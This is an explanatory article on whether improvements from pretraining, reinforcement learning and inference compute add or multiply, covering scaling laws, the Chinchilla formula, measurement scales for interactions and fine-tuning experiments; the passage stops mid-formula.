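# Do the gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute multiply?

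## Scaling laws and the three places where compute is spent

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a machine learning model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations. For large language models, researchers first fitted scaling laws to pretraining, which was for years by far the most expensive stage in building a model. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and on inference, when the finished model answers a query. Performance improves with compute at each stage, but it is much less clear how the improvements combine, and forecasts of AI progress depend on this.

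### One model from start to finish

During pretraining, a model with 70 billion parameters might process 1.4 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. The loss on ordinary text cannot fall to zero because nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will continue.

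A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning makes it behave more like an assistant. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining but on far less data.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself instead of imitating example answers. A program then checks the result, for example by comparing a final number with the answer key or running code against tests. Each attempt is usually called a rollout, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, the model writes a group of rollouts for each problem. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, and that a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average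 reward is then 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (here 0.43), so each correct rollout gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct rollouts more likely and those in wrong rollouts less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to break calculations into steps and check its own work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this kind of training the "de facto new major stage" of 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted.

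After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the developer can still improve the model's answers. The model can reason at greater length before answering, or it can make several attempts at the same query and submit one of them. Both methods use more inference compute on every query.

### What each stage costs

A model with N parameters does about 2N operations per token in a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4N operations per token. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe adds these to get 6N operations per token, or 6 × N × D for a training run on D tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, N counts the active ones. The estimate leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens,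 which adds a noticeable amount of computation in very long texts.

RL takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model has to generate its own training text. Each rollout token takes 2N FLOPs to generate and 6N to train on, for a total of 8N. Many RL set-ups also run the rollouts through a frozen copy of the model, which is used to keep the trained model close to its starting point. That adds another 2N, so total RL compute is usually 8 to 10 × N × rollout tokens.

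The table applies these rules to the 70-billion-parameter model. The pretraining figures match those of a real model, Chinchilla, which appears below. The other token counts are round numbers for illustration. The RL row assumes 100,000 problems, 16 rollouts per problem, and 10,000 tokens per rollout.

| Stage | Rule | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × N × tokens | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
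| Supervised fine-tuning | 6 × N × tokens | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| RL | 8 to 10 × N × tokens | 16 billion | 0.9 to 1.1 × 10²² |
| Inference, one long answer | 2 × N × tokens | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Inference, a billion long answers | 2 × N × tokens | 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

RL compute here is less than 2% of pretraining compute. The share was similarly low for an early real model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to a passage that Wolfe quotes. According to the same passage, RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, so low percentages from that period are a poor guide to later models. Inference compute is negligible for a single answer, but its total exceeds pretraining compute once enough people use the model.

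Operation counts make RL look more efficient than it is. A model generates text one token at a time, which keeps the chips less busy than training, when they can process a whole text at once. Rollouts also teach the model nothing if all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, because every reward then equals the group's average and every weight is zero. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* identifies information efficiency as the main difference between pretraining and RL: pretraining provides a token's worth of information at each step, whereas a checker gives a single verdict on a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens.

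### Power laws and the Chinchilla formula

A power law relates two quantities by a fixed exponent: y = a × x^p. When p is negative, y falls as x grows, and each tenfold increase in x shrinks y by the same proportion. Suppose a model's reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove, is 0.150 and falls with compute with an exponent of −0.18. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.18, or about 0.66, and brings it to 0.099. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 0.065 and then 0.043. Each step removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain shrinks while the compute needed for each step grows tenfold. On logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line, and Goldstein remarks in *scaling laws* that the line holds over many orders of magnitude.

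Kaplan and colleagues established such laws for language models in 2020 and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, based on more than 400 models ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The earlier work had used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation.

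They summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

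Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the formula with its original constants did not fit them. The reported error margins were also implausibly narrow, since margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 experiments. Their own fit agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, so it still supports the advice to scale model size and data together. The blog Shape of Code gives the refitted formula as L = 1.82 + 514.0/N^0.35 + 2115.2/D^0.37, and finds that correcting a small misreading of an axis changes 514.0 to 548.5. The constants are therefore accurate to perhaps one or two digits.

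With the refitted numbers, Chinchilla's size penalty is about 0.082 and its data penalty about 0.068, for a reducible loss of 0.150. Gopher's are 0.051 and 0.120, or 0.171 in all: a larger model, starved of data. (The exponent of −0.18 in the example above is what the formula implies when a developer splits compute between size and data in the best way.)

The formula adds the two penalties, so neither model size nor data makes the other more or less useful for reducing loss. Making Chinchilla ten times larger with the same data lowers its predicted loss by 0.0455. Training the original size on ten times the data lowers it by 0.0389, and doing both lowers it by 0.0844, the sum of the two. Neither resource can replace the other indefinitely. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of about 1.89. Hoffmann and colleagues took this additive form from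 a standard decomposition of error and then fitted its constants, so the lack of interaction is an assumption of the formula rather than an experimental finding.

Researchers in 2026 still use the formula, but are more cautious about what they use it for. In June, Lilian Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* described scaling laws as basically a framework for dividing limited compute between N and D. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but stresses that it is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use deliberately overtrain smaller models, using far more tokens per parameter. These models take more compute to train to a given loss, but less to run. The formula also has weaknesses as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test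 Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted it to low-compute runs and then predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### From loss to correct answers

Users care whether an answer is right, and loss is only a loose guide to accuracy. The refitted formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.02 between Gopher and Chinchilla. But Hoffmann and colleagues measured accuracies of 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects.

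For problems with a checkable answer, the usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt reaches 65% with ten attempts. This formula can fail when pass@1 is averaged over a whole test. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@10 is still 10%. Pass@k also counts successes that the user may never see, because a person or a program still has to recognise the correct attempt among the k.

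Neither measure can follow a rising power law all the way to 100%. Reducible loss can keep shrinking by a third without reaching zero, but accuracy climbs towards a fixed limit. If ten times the compute always multiplied accuracy by 1.5, a model at 20% would go to 30%, then 45%, then 67.5%, and then past 100%, so the curve has to bend before then. *Scaling Laws*, an online text, cites experiments by Brown and colleagues in which pass@k rose by a roughly constant amount each time k was multiplied by a given factor, and that line must flatten too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly relates the best benchmark scores to the logarithm of pretraining compute with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at the top. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore add many points of accuracy in the middle of the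 curve and almost none near either end.

### Ten times on all three

*How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an article by Briski on the chipmaker NVIDIA's blog, gives a popular description of the three stages. It names separate scaling laws for pretraining, post-training (all training after pretraining) and test-time compute (another name for inference compute). This framing comes from a vendor that sells the hardware for every stage, and Briski emphasises the demand each one creates. According to Briski, difficult queries can take over 100 times the compute of a single quick answer, and post-training can take around 30 times that of pretraining. The second figure covers all the models that many organisations might derive from one original, so it is not comparable with the RL share of a single model. The categories are also not cleanly separated. Briski lists best-of-n sampling,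 in which a model writes several answers and a scoring model picks one, under post-training, although it leaves the parameters unchanged and would ordinarily count as inference.

The article gives no formula for the second and third laws, and it leaves open what happens when a developer increases compute at all three stages at once. Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems on some test, and ten times the compute at any one stage, with the other two unchanged, would raise this to 30%. If the gains add, ten times the compute at all three stages gives 50%. If they multiply, it gives 20% × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 67.5%. If one stage limits what the others can do, the result could be far lower than either figure.

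A tenfold increase also means very different amounts of compute for RL and pretraining. For the model in the table, multiplying RL compute by ten adds at most 10²³ operations, while multiplying pretraining compute by ten adds more than fifty times as many. Pretraining choices also affect the compute needed for RL and inference, because model size, N, appears in every rule. If a developer uses ten times as much pretraining compute and scales model size and data equally, the model becomes about 3.2 times as large, and each rollout token and answer token then takes about 3.2 times as much compute.

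The same arithmetic gives an impossible result for a stronger model. If accuracy starts at 40% instead of 20% and each of the three stages still multiplies it by 1.5, the final accuracy is 135%. Gains in accuracy therefore cannot multiply without limit, though gains on some other scale might, so whether the gains multiply depends first on what one measures.

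## What it means for gains to multiply

Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems on a test, and either more pretraining compute or more RL compute alone would raise this to 20%. Two improvements do not interact if each has the same effect with or without the other. But "the same effect" could mean the same gain in percentage points, the same proportional rise in successes or the same proportional fall in errors. Each meaning gives a different prediction for the two improvements together.

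### Four predictions from the same numbers

If the gains add in percentage points, each improvement contributes 10 points and the model reaches 30%. This would happen if pretraining and RL each let the model solve a separate tenth of the problems.

The combined accuracy is slightly lower if the reductions in error rate multiply. Each improvement alone reduces the error rate from 90% to 80%, so it fixes one failure in nine. If each still fixes one in nine of the remaining failures when the other is in place, the error rate falls to 90% × 8/9 × 8/9, or 71.1%, and accuracy is 28.9%. This is below 30% because the two improvements sometimes fix the same problem.

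Multiplying success rates gives a much higher figure. If every problem has two steps, pretraining might double the chance of getting one right, and RL might double the chance of getting the other right. Each improvement alone would then double accuracy, and both together would quadruple it, from 10% to 40%.

Gains can also multiply the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The model starts with odds of 1 to 9, and either improvement alone raises them to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. If the gains multiply, both improvements together give odds of 0.5625 to 1, or an accuracy of 36%. Statisticians often use this scale for yes-or-no outcomes, partly because multiplying the odds can never push a probability above 100%.

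Suppose the developer makes both improvements and measures 33%. The improvements reinforce each other in percentage points, because 33% is more than 30%, but partly cancel in odds, because 33% is less than 36%. Both readings are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for a much harder test and a much easier one.

| Meaning of "no interaction" | 0.1% with neither, 0.2% with either | 10% with neither, 20% with either | 90% with neither, 95% with either |
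|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates multiply | 0.30% | 28.9% | 97.5% |
| Percentage points add | 0.30% | 30% | 100% |
| Odds multiply | 0.40% | 36% | 97.6% |
| Success rates multiply | 0.40% | 40% | 100.3% (impossible) |

On the hard test, multiplying the odds multiplies the success rate by almost exactly the same factor, and on the easy test it divides the error rate by roughly that factor. So if odds multiply at every level, someone who counts percentage points will see more than the sum of the gains while the test is hard (0.40% against 0.30%) and less than the sum once models have nearly solved it (97.6% against 100%), even though pretraining and RL still work together in the same way. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, an article on statistical methods in psychology, lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where interactions appear or disappear with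 the choice of scale, and benchmark scores usually fit both descriptions.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago in research on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition, because the probability of recall is only an indirect measure of the information left in memory, and nobody knows the exact function that links them. Loftus drew four possible functions. Under two of them, people do forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under another, they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the last, they forget faster in the condition with the smaller drop.

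*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives a simpler example, a 100 km car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h both add 10 km/h, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. The gain therefore depends on the starting speed when it is measured in minutes, but not when it is measured in km/h.

An interaction is removable if some monotonic change of scale, meaning one that keeps all results in the same order, makes it vanish. In the example of the 10% model, the interaction is removable whenever the joint result is above 20%. If the joint result is 33%, for instance, the gains add exactly on a scale that counts 10% as 0, 20% as 1 and 33% as 2. If the joint result is 20% or less, the interaction is not removable, because RL helps the model on its own but does nothing, or does harm, after the extra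 pretraining, and this is true on every such scale. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction and shows that, in an experiment with two levels of each factor, it is the only kind that no monotonic change of scale can remove.

Knowing something about how accuracy depends on a model's underlying ability can help. If accuracy rises ever more slowly as ability grows, the step from 20% to 30% takes more ability than the step from 10% to 20%. A joint result of 30% or more would then show that the improvements reinforce each other in ability. But an S-shaped curve gets steeper before it flattens, and Loftus finds that knowing only that a curve is S-shaped is no better than knowing only that it rises. Benchmark scores tend to follow S-shaped curves as pretraining compute grows, so we usually can't draw this inference from them.

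Experiments with more levels can tell more. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out a theory called conjoint measurement, which asks when the joint effects of two factors allow an additive scale. In a passage that *Fundamental Measurement* quotes, they describe it as a set of axioms for comparing the effects of pairs, each made up of two different kinds of quantity. One condition is double cancellation, which Loftus illustrates with made-up recall probabilities. Here the same numbers stand for a model's accuracy at three levels of pretraining compute and three of RL compute:

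| | Low pretraining | Medium pretraining | High pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| High RL | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium RL | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Low RL | 10% | 35% | 40% |

Suppose that on some scale each result is the sum of a pretraining contribution and an RL contribution. High RL with medium pretraining (70%) beats medium RL with high pretraining (65%), and medium RL with low pretraining (45%) beats low RL with medium pretraining (35%). When we add these two inequalities, the medium contributions cancel, so high RL with low pretraining must beat low RL with high pretraining. It does, by 50% to 40%. If low RL with high pretraining scored 55% instead, the inequality would fail, and no change of scale could make the gains additive. Real measurements contain noise, so a narrow failure may be due to chance. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) is about testing statistically whether a change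 of scale can remove an interaction.

### Two laws for reducible loss

Instead of looking for a scale on which gains add, researchers who fit joint scaling laws usually choose one in advance. For language models this is often the reducible loss, L − E. If C1 and C2 are the amounts of compute spent on two stages, the multiplicative law is

L − E = A × C1^−a × C2^−b

and the additive law is

L − E = A × C1^−a + B × C2^−b.

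The Chinchilla formula has the additive form, with model size and training data in place of C1 and C2. Both laws pass the double-cancellation test, because the additive law is already a sum and the multiplicative law becomes one when we take logarithms. A finding that pretraining and RL "do not interact" is therefore compatible with either law unless we know which scale it refers to.

The multiplicative and additive laws can look far apart numerically. With a = b = 0.05, a tenfold increase in one input introduces a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.891. Under the multiplicative law, increasing both inputs tenfold applies this factor twice, which multiplies reducible loss by 0.794, a 21% cut. Under the additive law, each input shrinks only its own term, so the same increase multiplies each term, and therefore their total, by 0.891, an 11% cut.

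Most of this gap comes from using the same exponents in both laws. A developer who has measured each input's effect separately would choose exponents to match those measurements. Suppose ten times as much of either input alone cuts reducible loss by 10.9%. The multiplicative law fits this with exponents of 0.05, while the additive law needs about 0.107, because each input acts on only half of the loss. With ten times as much of both, the additive law predicts a slightly larger cut than the multiplicative law, 21.7% compared with 20.6%.

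The predictions of the multiplicative and additive laws diverge when one input grows much more than the other. If C1 grows a millionfold and C2 stays fixed, 50% of the reducible loss remains under the multiplicative law and 61% under the additive law. As C1 grows further, the remaining share falls towards zero under the multiplicative law, but it cannot fall below 50% under the additive law because C2's term is unchanged. Which law is right therefore matters much more for forecasts that scale up one stage alone than for forecasts in which both grow in step.

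If a developer always increases C1 and C2 in the same proportion, the results cannot distinguish the multiplicative law from the additive one. A multiplicative law with two exponents of 0.05 and an additive law with two exponents of 0.1 then give the same curve. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves a version of this for model size and data. Adding an interaction term makes the problem worse, and researchers may need runs at three or more different ratios to estimate that term.

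Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, compared the additive and multiplicative forms on models that answer questions about images. They varied the size of the language model and the number of tokens that represent the image, testing 650 combinations with 26 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and images from 224 pixels to 8K. The additive form fitted best for its number of parameters, and the multiplicative form had a squared error 53.2% higher. Earlier work on such models had proposed a law that multiplied the two inputs, without testing an additive one. The result applies to the share of questions answered wrongly, and the ranking could have been different if they had fitted the logarithm of the odds instead.

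### Exchange rates

An exchange rate is the increase in one kind of compute that gives the same performance as a stated increase in another. Suppose that ten times the RL compute and thirty times the pretraining compute each bring the 10% model to 20%. The two resulting models have the same accuracy, so they also have the same error rate, the same odds and the same value of any other measure calculated from accuracy alone. Changing between these scales doesn't change which models perform equally well, so thirty times the pretraining compute is equivalent to ten times the RL compute on all of them.

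Compute leaves little room for this kind of relabelling. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes the physicist Norman Campbell, who wrote in 1920 that weight and length are perfectly measurable because there is a physical process for adding them. Operations can be added too. If two training runs each take 10²³ operations, together they take 2 × 10²³. There is no comparable way to add two accuracies. An exchange rate therefore compares two quantities that have natural units, and performance is used only to decide when two models are equally good.

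Recent work on pretraining shows the difference between an interaction in the loss and an interaction in the exchange rate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the Chinchilla formula by raising the sum of its two terms to a power k:

L − E = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the original formula. With any other k, the benefit of more data depends on model size. On 404 pretraining configurations, the new formula reduced the average error in predicting the loss of larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. The original formula did worst where model size and data were most out of balance, as we would expect if it leaves out a real interaction between them.

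Raising the reducible loss to the power 1/k removes this interaction by turning the right-hand side back into a plain sum. Two combinations of N and D that give the same sum inside the brackets also give the same loss, whatever the value of k, so k has no effect on how much data makes up for a smaller model. Videau and colleagues find that the rule for dividing a compute budget keeps the same algebraic form. Its constants change, because the new formula fits the runs with different values of A, B, α and β. At frontier scale, the two fits give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ a hundredfold. Exchange rates do not depend on the scale used to measure loss, but estimates of them can be badly wrong if the formula fits poorly.

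### Two tests of the multiplicative law

Under the multiplicative law, ten times as much C2 multiplies reducible loss by 10^−b. Multiplying C1 by r multiplies reducible loss by r^−a, which is the same reduction when r = 10^(b/a). This factor does not depend on the starting amounts of C1 and C2, so the exchange rate is constant. If b is half of a, for example, ten times as much C2 always has the same effect as about 3.2 times as much C1. On a chart with logarithmic axes for C1 and C2, combinations with equal performance lie on parallel straight lines.

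Under the additive law, the rate depends on the current sizes of the two terms. With both exponents at 0.05 again, a tenfold increase in C2 lowers the loss as much as a tenfold increase in C1 when the terms are equal, only about a threefold increase when C2's term is half the size of C1's, and a 135-fold increase when it is twice the size. When C2's term is more than about nine times the size of C1's, no increase in C1 can match the tenfold increase in C2. Even when both inputs grow in step, the rate changes if their exponents differ, because the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster. The other term then makes up more and more of the loss, and adding compute to the input with the larger exponent lowers the loss less and less.

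How soon this becomes visible depends on the exponents. With exponents of 0.05 and C2 fixed, C1 must grow about a millionfold for its term to halve. With an exponent of 0.35, like the one for model size in the refitted Chinchilla formula, a sevenfold increase is enough. So when the exponents are small, a rate that looks constant across a narrow experiment is weak evidence for the multiplicative law.

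Another test is how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between the two stages. At the best division, moving a little compute from one stage to the other brings no gain. Under the multiplicative law, each operation added to C1 reduces the reducible loss by a fraction a/C1, and each operation added to C2 reduces it by b/C2. Setting these equal gives C1/C2 = a/b, so the best share for C1 is a/(a + b) at every budget. With a = 0.06 and b = 0.02, for instance, C1 should get 75%.

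The same holds when a unit of compute in one stage uses more of the budget than a unit in another. If C2 is inference compute per query and the developer expects a hundred times as many queries within the same total budget, the best share for inference does not change, and each query gets a hundredth as much compute.

Under the additive law, the best share shifts towards the input with the smaller exponent as the budget grows, though often slowly. For example, if a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and an even split is best at today's budget, the best share for C2 rises to about 58% when the budget is a thousand times larger. If the two exponents are equal, the best share stays constant under the additive law too, so a constant share can support the multiplicative law only when other evidence shows that the exponents differ.

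A large change in the best share counts against the multiplicative law, because fixed values of a and b cannot produce one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve chess puzzles and varied the compute spent on pretraining and RL. For their model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

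The share above is for pass@1. On pass@16, they found smaller gains from RL, and additional pretraining was often the better use of compute. A test's average pass@1 does not determine its average pass@16, so two models can score the same on one and differently on the other. Exchange rates can therefore depend on what the developer wants from the model, even though they don't depend on the scale used to measure performance.

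### Substitutes, complements and effective compute

Under the multiplicative law for loss, each input makes the other less useful, so the two are substitutes, even though multiplying gains may seem to imply that they are complements. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) defines these terms for two kinds of training data, and the definition works equally well for two kinds of compute. Inputs are complements if more of one increases the reduction in loss from an extra unit of the other, and substitutes if it decreases that reduction. The mixed second derivative of the loss with respect to the two inputs is negative for complements, positive for substitutes and zero for independent inputs.

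For the multiplicative law this derivative is a × b × A × C1^(−a−1) × C2^(−b−1), which is always positive, so the inputs are substitutes. Increasing either input tenfold removes 10.9% of the remaining reducible loss. When the developer increases both, the second increase removes 10.9% of a smaller amount. The proportional gains multiply, but the total cut is 20.6%, less than the 21.7% sum of the separate cuts. For the additive law the derivative is zero. In the pretraining runs that Videau and colleagues analysed, it was mostly negative, the opposite sign from the multiplicative law, so model size and data were complements.

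"Substitute" also has an everyday meaning, that one thing can replace another. Under the multiplicative law, enough C1 can make up for any shortage of C2, as long as there is some C2. Under the additive law, a shortage of C2 sets a floor that no amount of C1 can get below.

Forecasters often turn gains of different kinds into a single quantity, effective compute. This is the amount of compute of a reference kind that would give the observed performance. With C1 as the reference and C2 at some fixed starting level, the multiplicative law gives

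effective compute = C1 × (C2 / starting C2)^(b/a).

If b = a, ten times as much of both inputs gives 100 times the effective compute. If b is half of a, it gives about 32 times. In this sense, gains can multiply without reference to a particular benchmark. The only requirements are that performance depends on C1 and C2 through this product and improves as the product grows. Accuracy may follow an S-shaped curve capped at 100% while the gains in effective compute keep multiplying.

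If the additive law's two terms start equal and both exponents are 0.05, ten times as much C2 alone is worth ten times as much C1. Increasing both tenfold is then worth 135 times as much C1, and increasing both a hundredfold is worth about 40,000 times as much, compared with 100 and 10,000 under the multiplicative law. These figures are large because the reference model has only the starting amount of C2 and needs enormous amounts of C1 to compensate, not because the model being measured improves especially fast. Once both inputs have grown about a millionfold, no amount of C1 lets the reference model match it, so effective compute has no finite value. Rapid growth in effective compute can therefore be a sign that the reference model has reached a limit.

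The same caution applies to published exchange rates. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times the inference compute typically brings the same gain as 10,000 times the RL compute. If the multiplicative law holds, the exponent for inference is twice the exponent for RL, and 10 times the inference compute brings the same gain as 100 times the RL compute at every level. One ratio cannot show whether the law holds, because the law predicts that the ratio stays the same as the amounts change. Some tasks may have no such ratio. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that inference compute often looks like the more efficient way to improve on tasks that a model can already solve with enough of it, but adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute.

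## Pretraining and fine-tuning data: a direct test of adding against multiplying

Supervised fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can tune the same pretrained models on datasets of many sizes and check whether the additive or the multiplicative law predicts the results better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison at Google in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, using models of up to 16 billion parameters. The multiplicative law predicted the results slightly better on average, but its advantage was clear in only one of their main comparisons.

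### Two laws fitted to the same runs

Zhang and colleagues pretrained one set of models on English and German text and another on English and Chinese. Each set had models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them to translate from English and to summarise articles, using up to 25 million examples for English–Chinese translation.

They used three fine-tuning methods. Full tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, which amount to about 0.2% of the parameters in the smallest model. Prompt tuning also freezes the model and trains only a short series of vectors placed in front of the text.

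Each law combined the amount of fine-tuning data with either model size or the amount of pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues fitted the laws to some of the runs and used them to predict the rest. The table gives the average gap between prediction and measurement across the three tuning methods.

| Task | Combined with fine-tuning data | Multiplicative law | Additive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Model size | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
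| English–German translation | Pretraining data | 0.0068 | 0.0069 |
| English–Chinese translation | Model size | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| English–Chinese translation | Pretraining data | 0.0049 | 0.0051 |
| Summarisation | Model size | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Summarisation | Pretraining data | 0.0070 | 0.0050 |

For model size in English–German translation, the multiplicative law has a clearly lower average error than the additive law, with one fewer constant to fit. Most of the difference comes from full tuning, where its error is 0.0052 against 0.012. With LoRA, the additive law has a slightly lower error. For pretraining data in the same task, the average errors are almost equal, but the additive law predicts full tuning better (0.0048 against 0.0057) and the multiplicative law predicts prompt tuning better. On summarisation, the additive law has the lower average error for both model size and pretraining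 data. Zhang and colleagues write that the two laws "perform similarly", and they chose the multiplicative one for its slightly lower average error.

The experiment had little chance of distinguishing the additive law from the multiplicative one for pretraining data. The two laws diverge most when one input grows far more than the other, but the English–German models saw between 84 and 283 billion tokens, only a 3.4-fold range. The held-out amount, 209 billion, fell within that range. With the fitted exponent of 0.21 for full tuning, reducible loss falls by only 22% across the range. Zhang and colleagues also saved compute by using checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, instead of running a separate pretraining run for each amount of data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was still high at the early checkpoints. This may have made short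 pretraining look worse than necessary, as in the 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues.

Model size covered a wider range, but only four sizes were used for fitting, and the test was a single 16-billion-parameter model for each language pair. The English–Chinese test model had an unstable pretraining run and performed worse than its pretraining curve predicted. Both laws then had large errors in predicting its performance after LoRA and prompt tuning, so the English–Chinese errors for model size are weak evidence of which law is right.

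If the multiplicative law holds, its fitted exponents show how much more model size or pretraining data would match a given increase in fine-tuning data. For full tuning, ten times the fine-tuning data is equivalent to 1.9 to 2.6 times the model size, or 5 to 7 times the pretraining data, depending on the task. For LoRA, the same increase is equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.9 times the model size, or 1.4 to 2.8 times the pretraining data. The value of pretraining relative to fine-tuning data therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning method.

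### Later comparisons

Two later papers also support multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) compared the laws on fine-tuning loss across domains of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that the multiplicative law fitted best. Its models were pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models also had more pretraining data, and the result cannot separate the effects of the two. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied models that search a collection by turning queries and documents into vectors. A multiplicative law in model size and the number of unique fine-tuning examples fitted much better than the formulas used for pretraining.

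*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that the additive law did better for models that continue pretraining on long documents. An alternative in which the benefit of long documents depends on model size was less accurate in all four extrapolation tests. Another, which used the coupling exponent of Videau and colleagues, had no consistent advantage over the additive law. The paper does not rule out other kinds of interaction. Continued pretraining has the same next-token objective as ordinary pretraining, for which the additive form is standard, so the choice of law may depend on how much the second stage differs from the first.

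### Pretraining as a supply of fine-tuning data

An older approach measures pretraining by the amount of fine-tuning data it replaces. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained some models from scratch on Python code, and pretrained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on the same code. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the additional Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

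When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple product described the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. For models pretrained on text, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning dataset, but the multiplier, D_T/D_F, shrinks as that dataset grows. Ten times as much Python data increases D_T only about 1.5 times (10^0.18), so the multiplier drops to about 15% of its earlier value. Pretraining therefore helps most when a developer has very little data for the task.

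Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages raised k elevenfold and lowered α to 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. Pretraining data closer to Python therefore helped most when there was the least Python to fine-tune on. But Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining, so their law cannot predict the effect of ten times as much.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, turned the same idea into a formula for loss:

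L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

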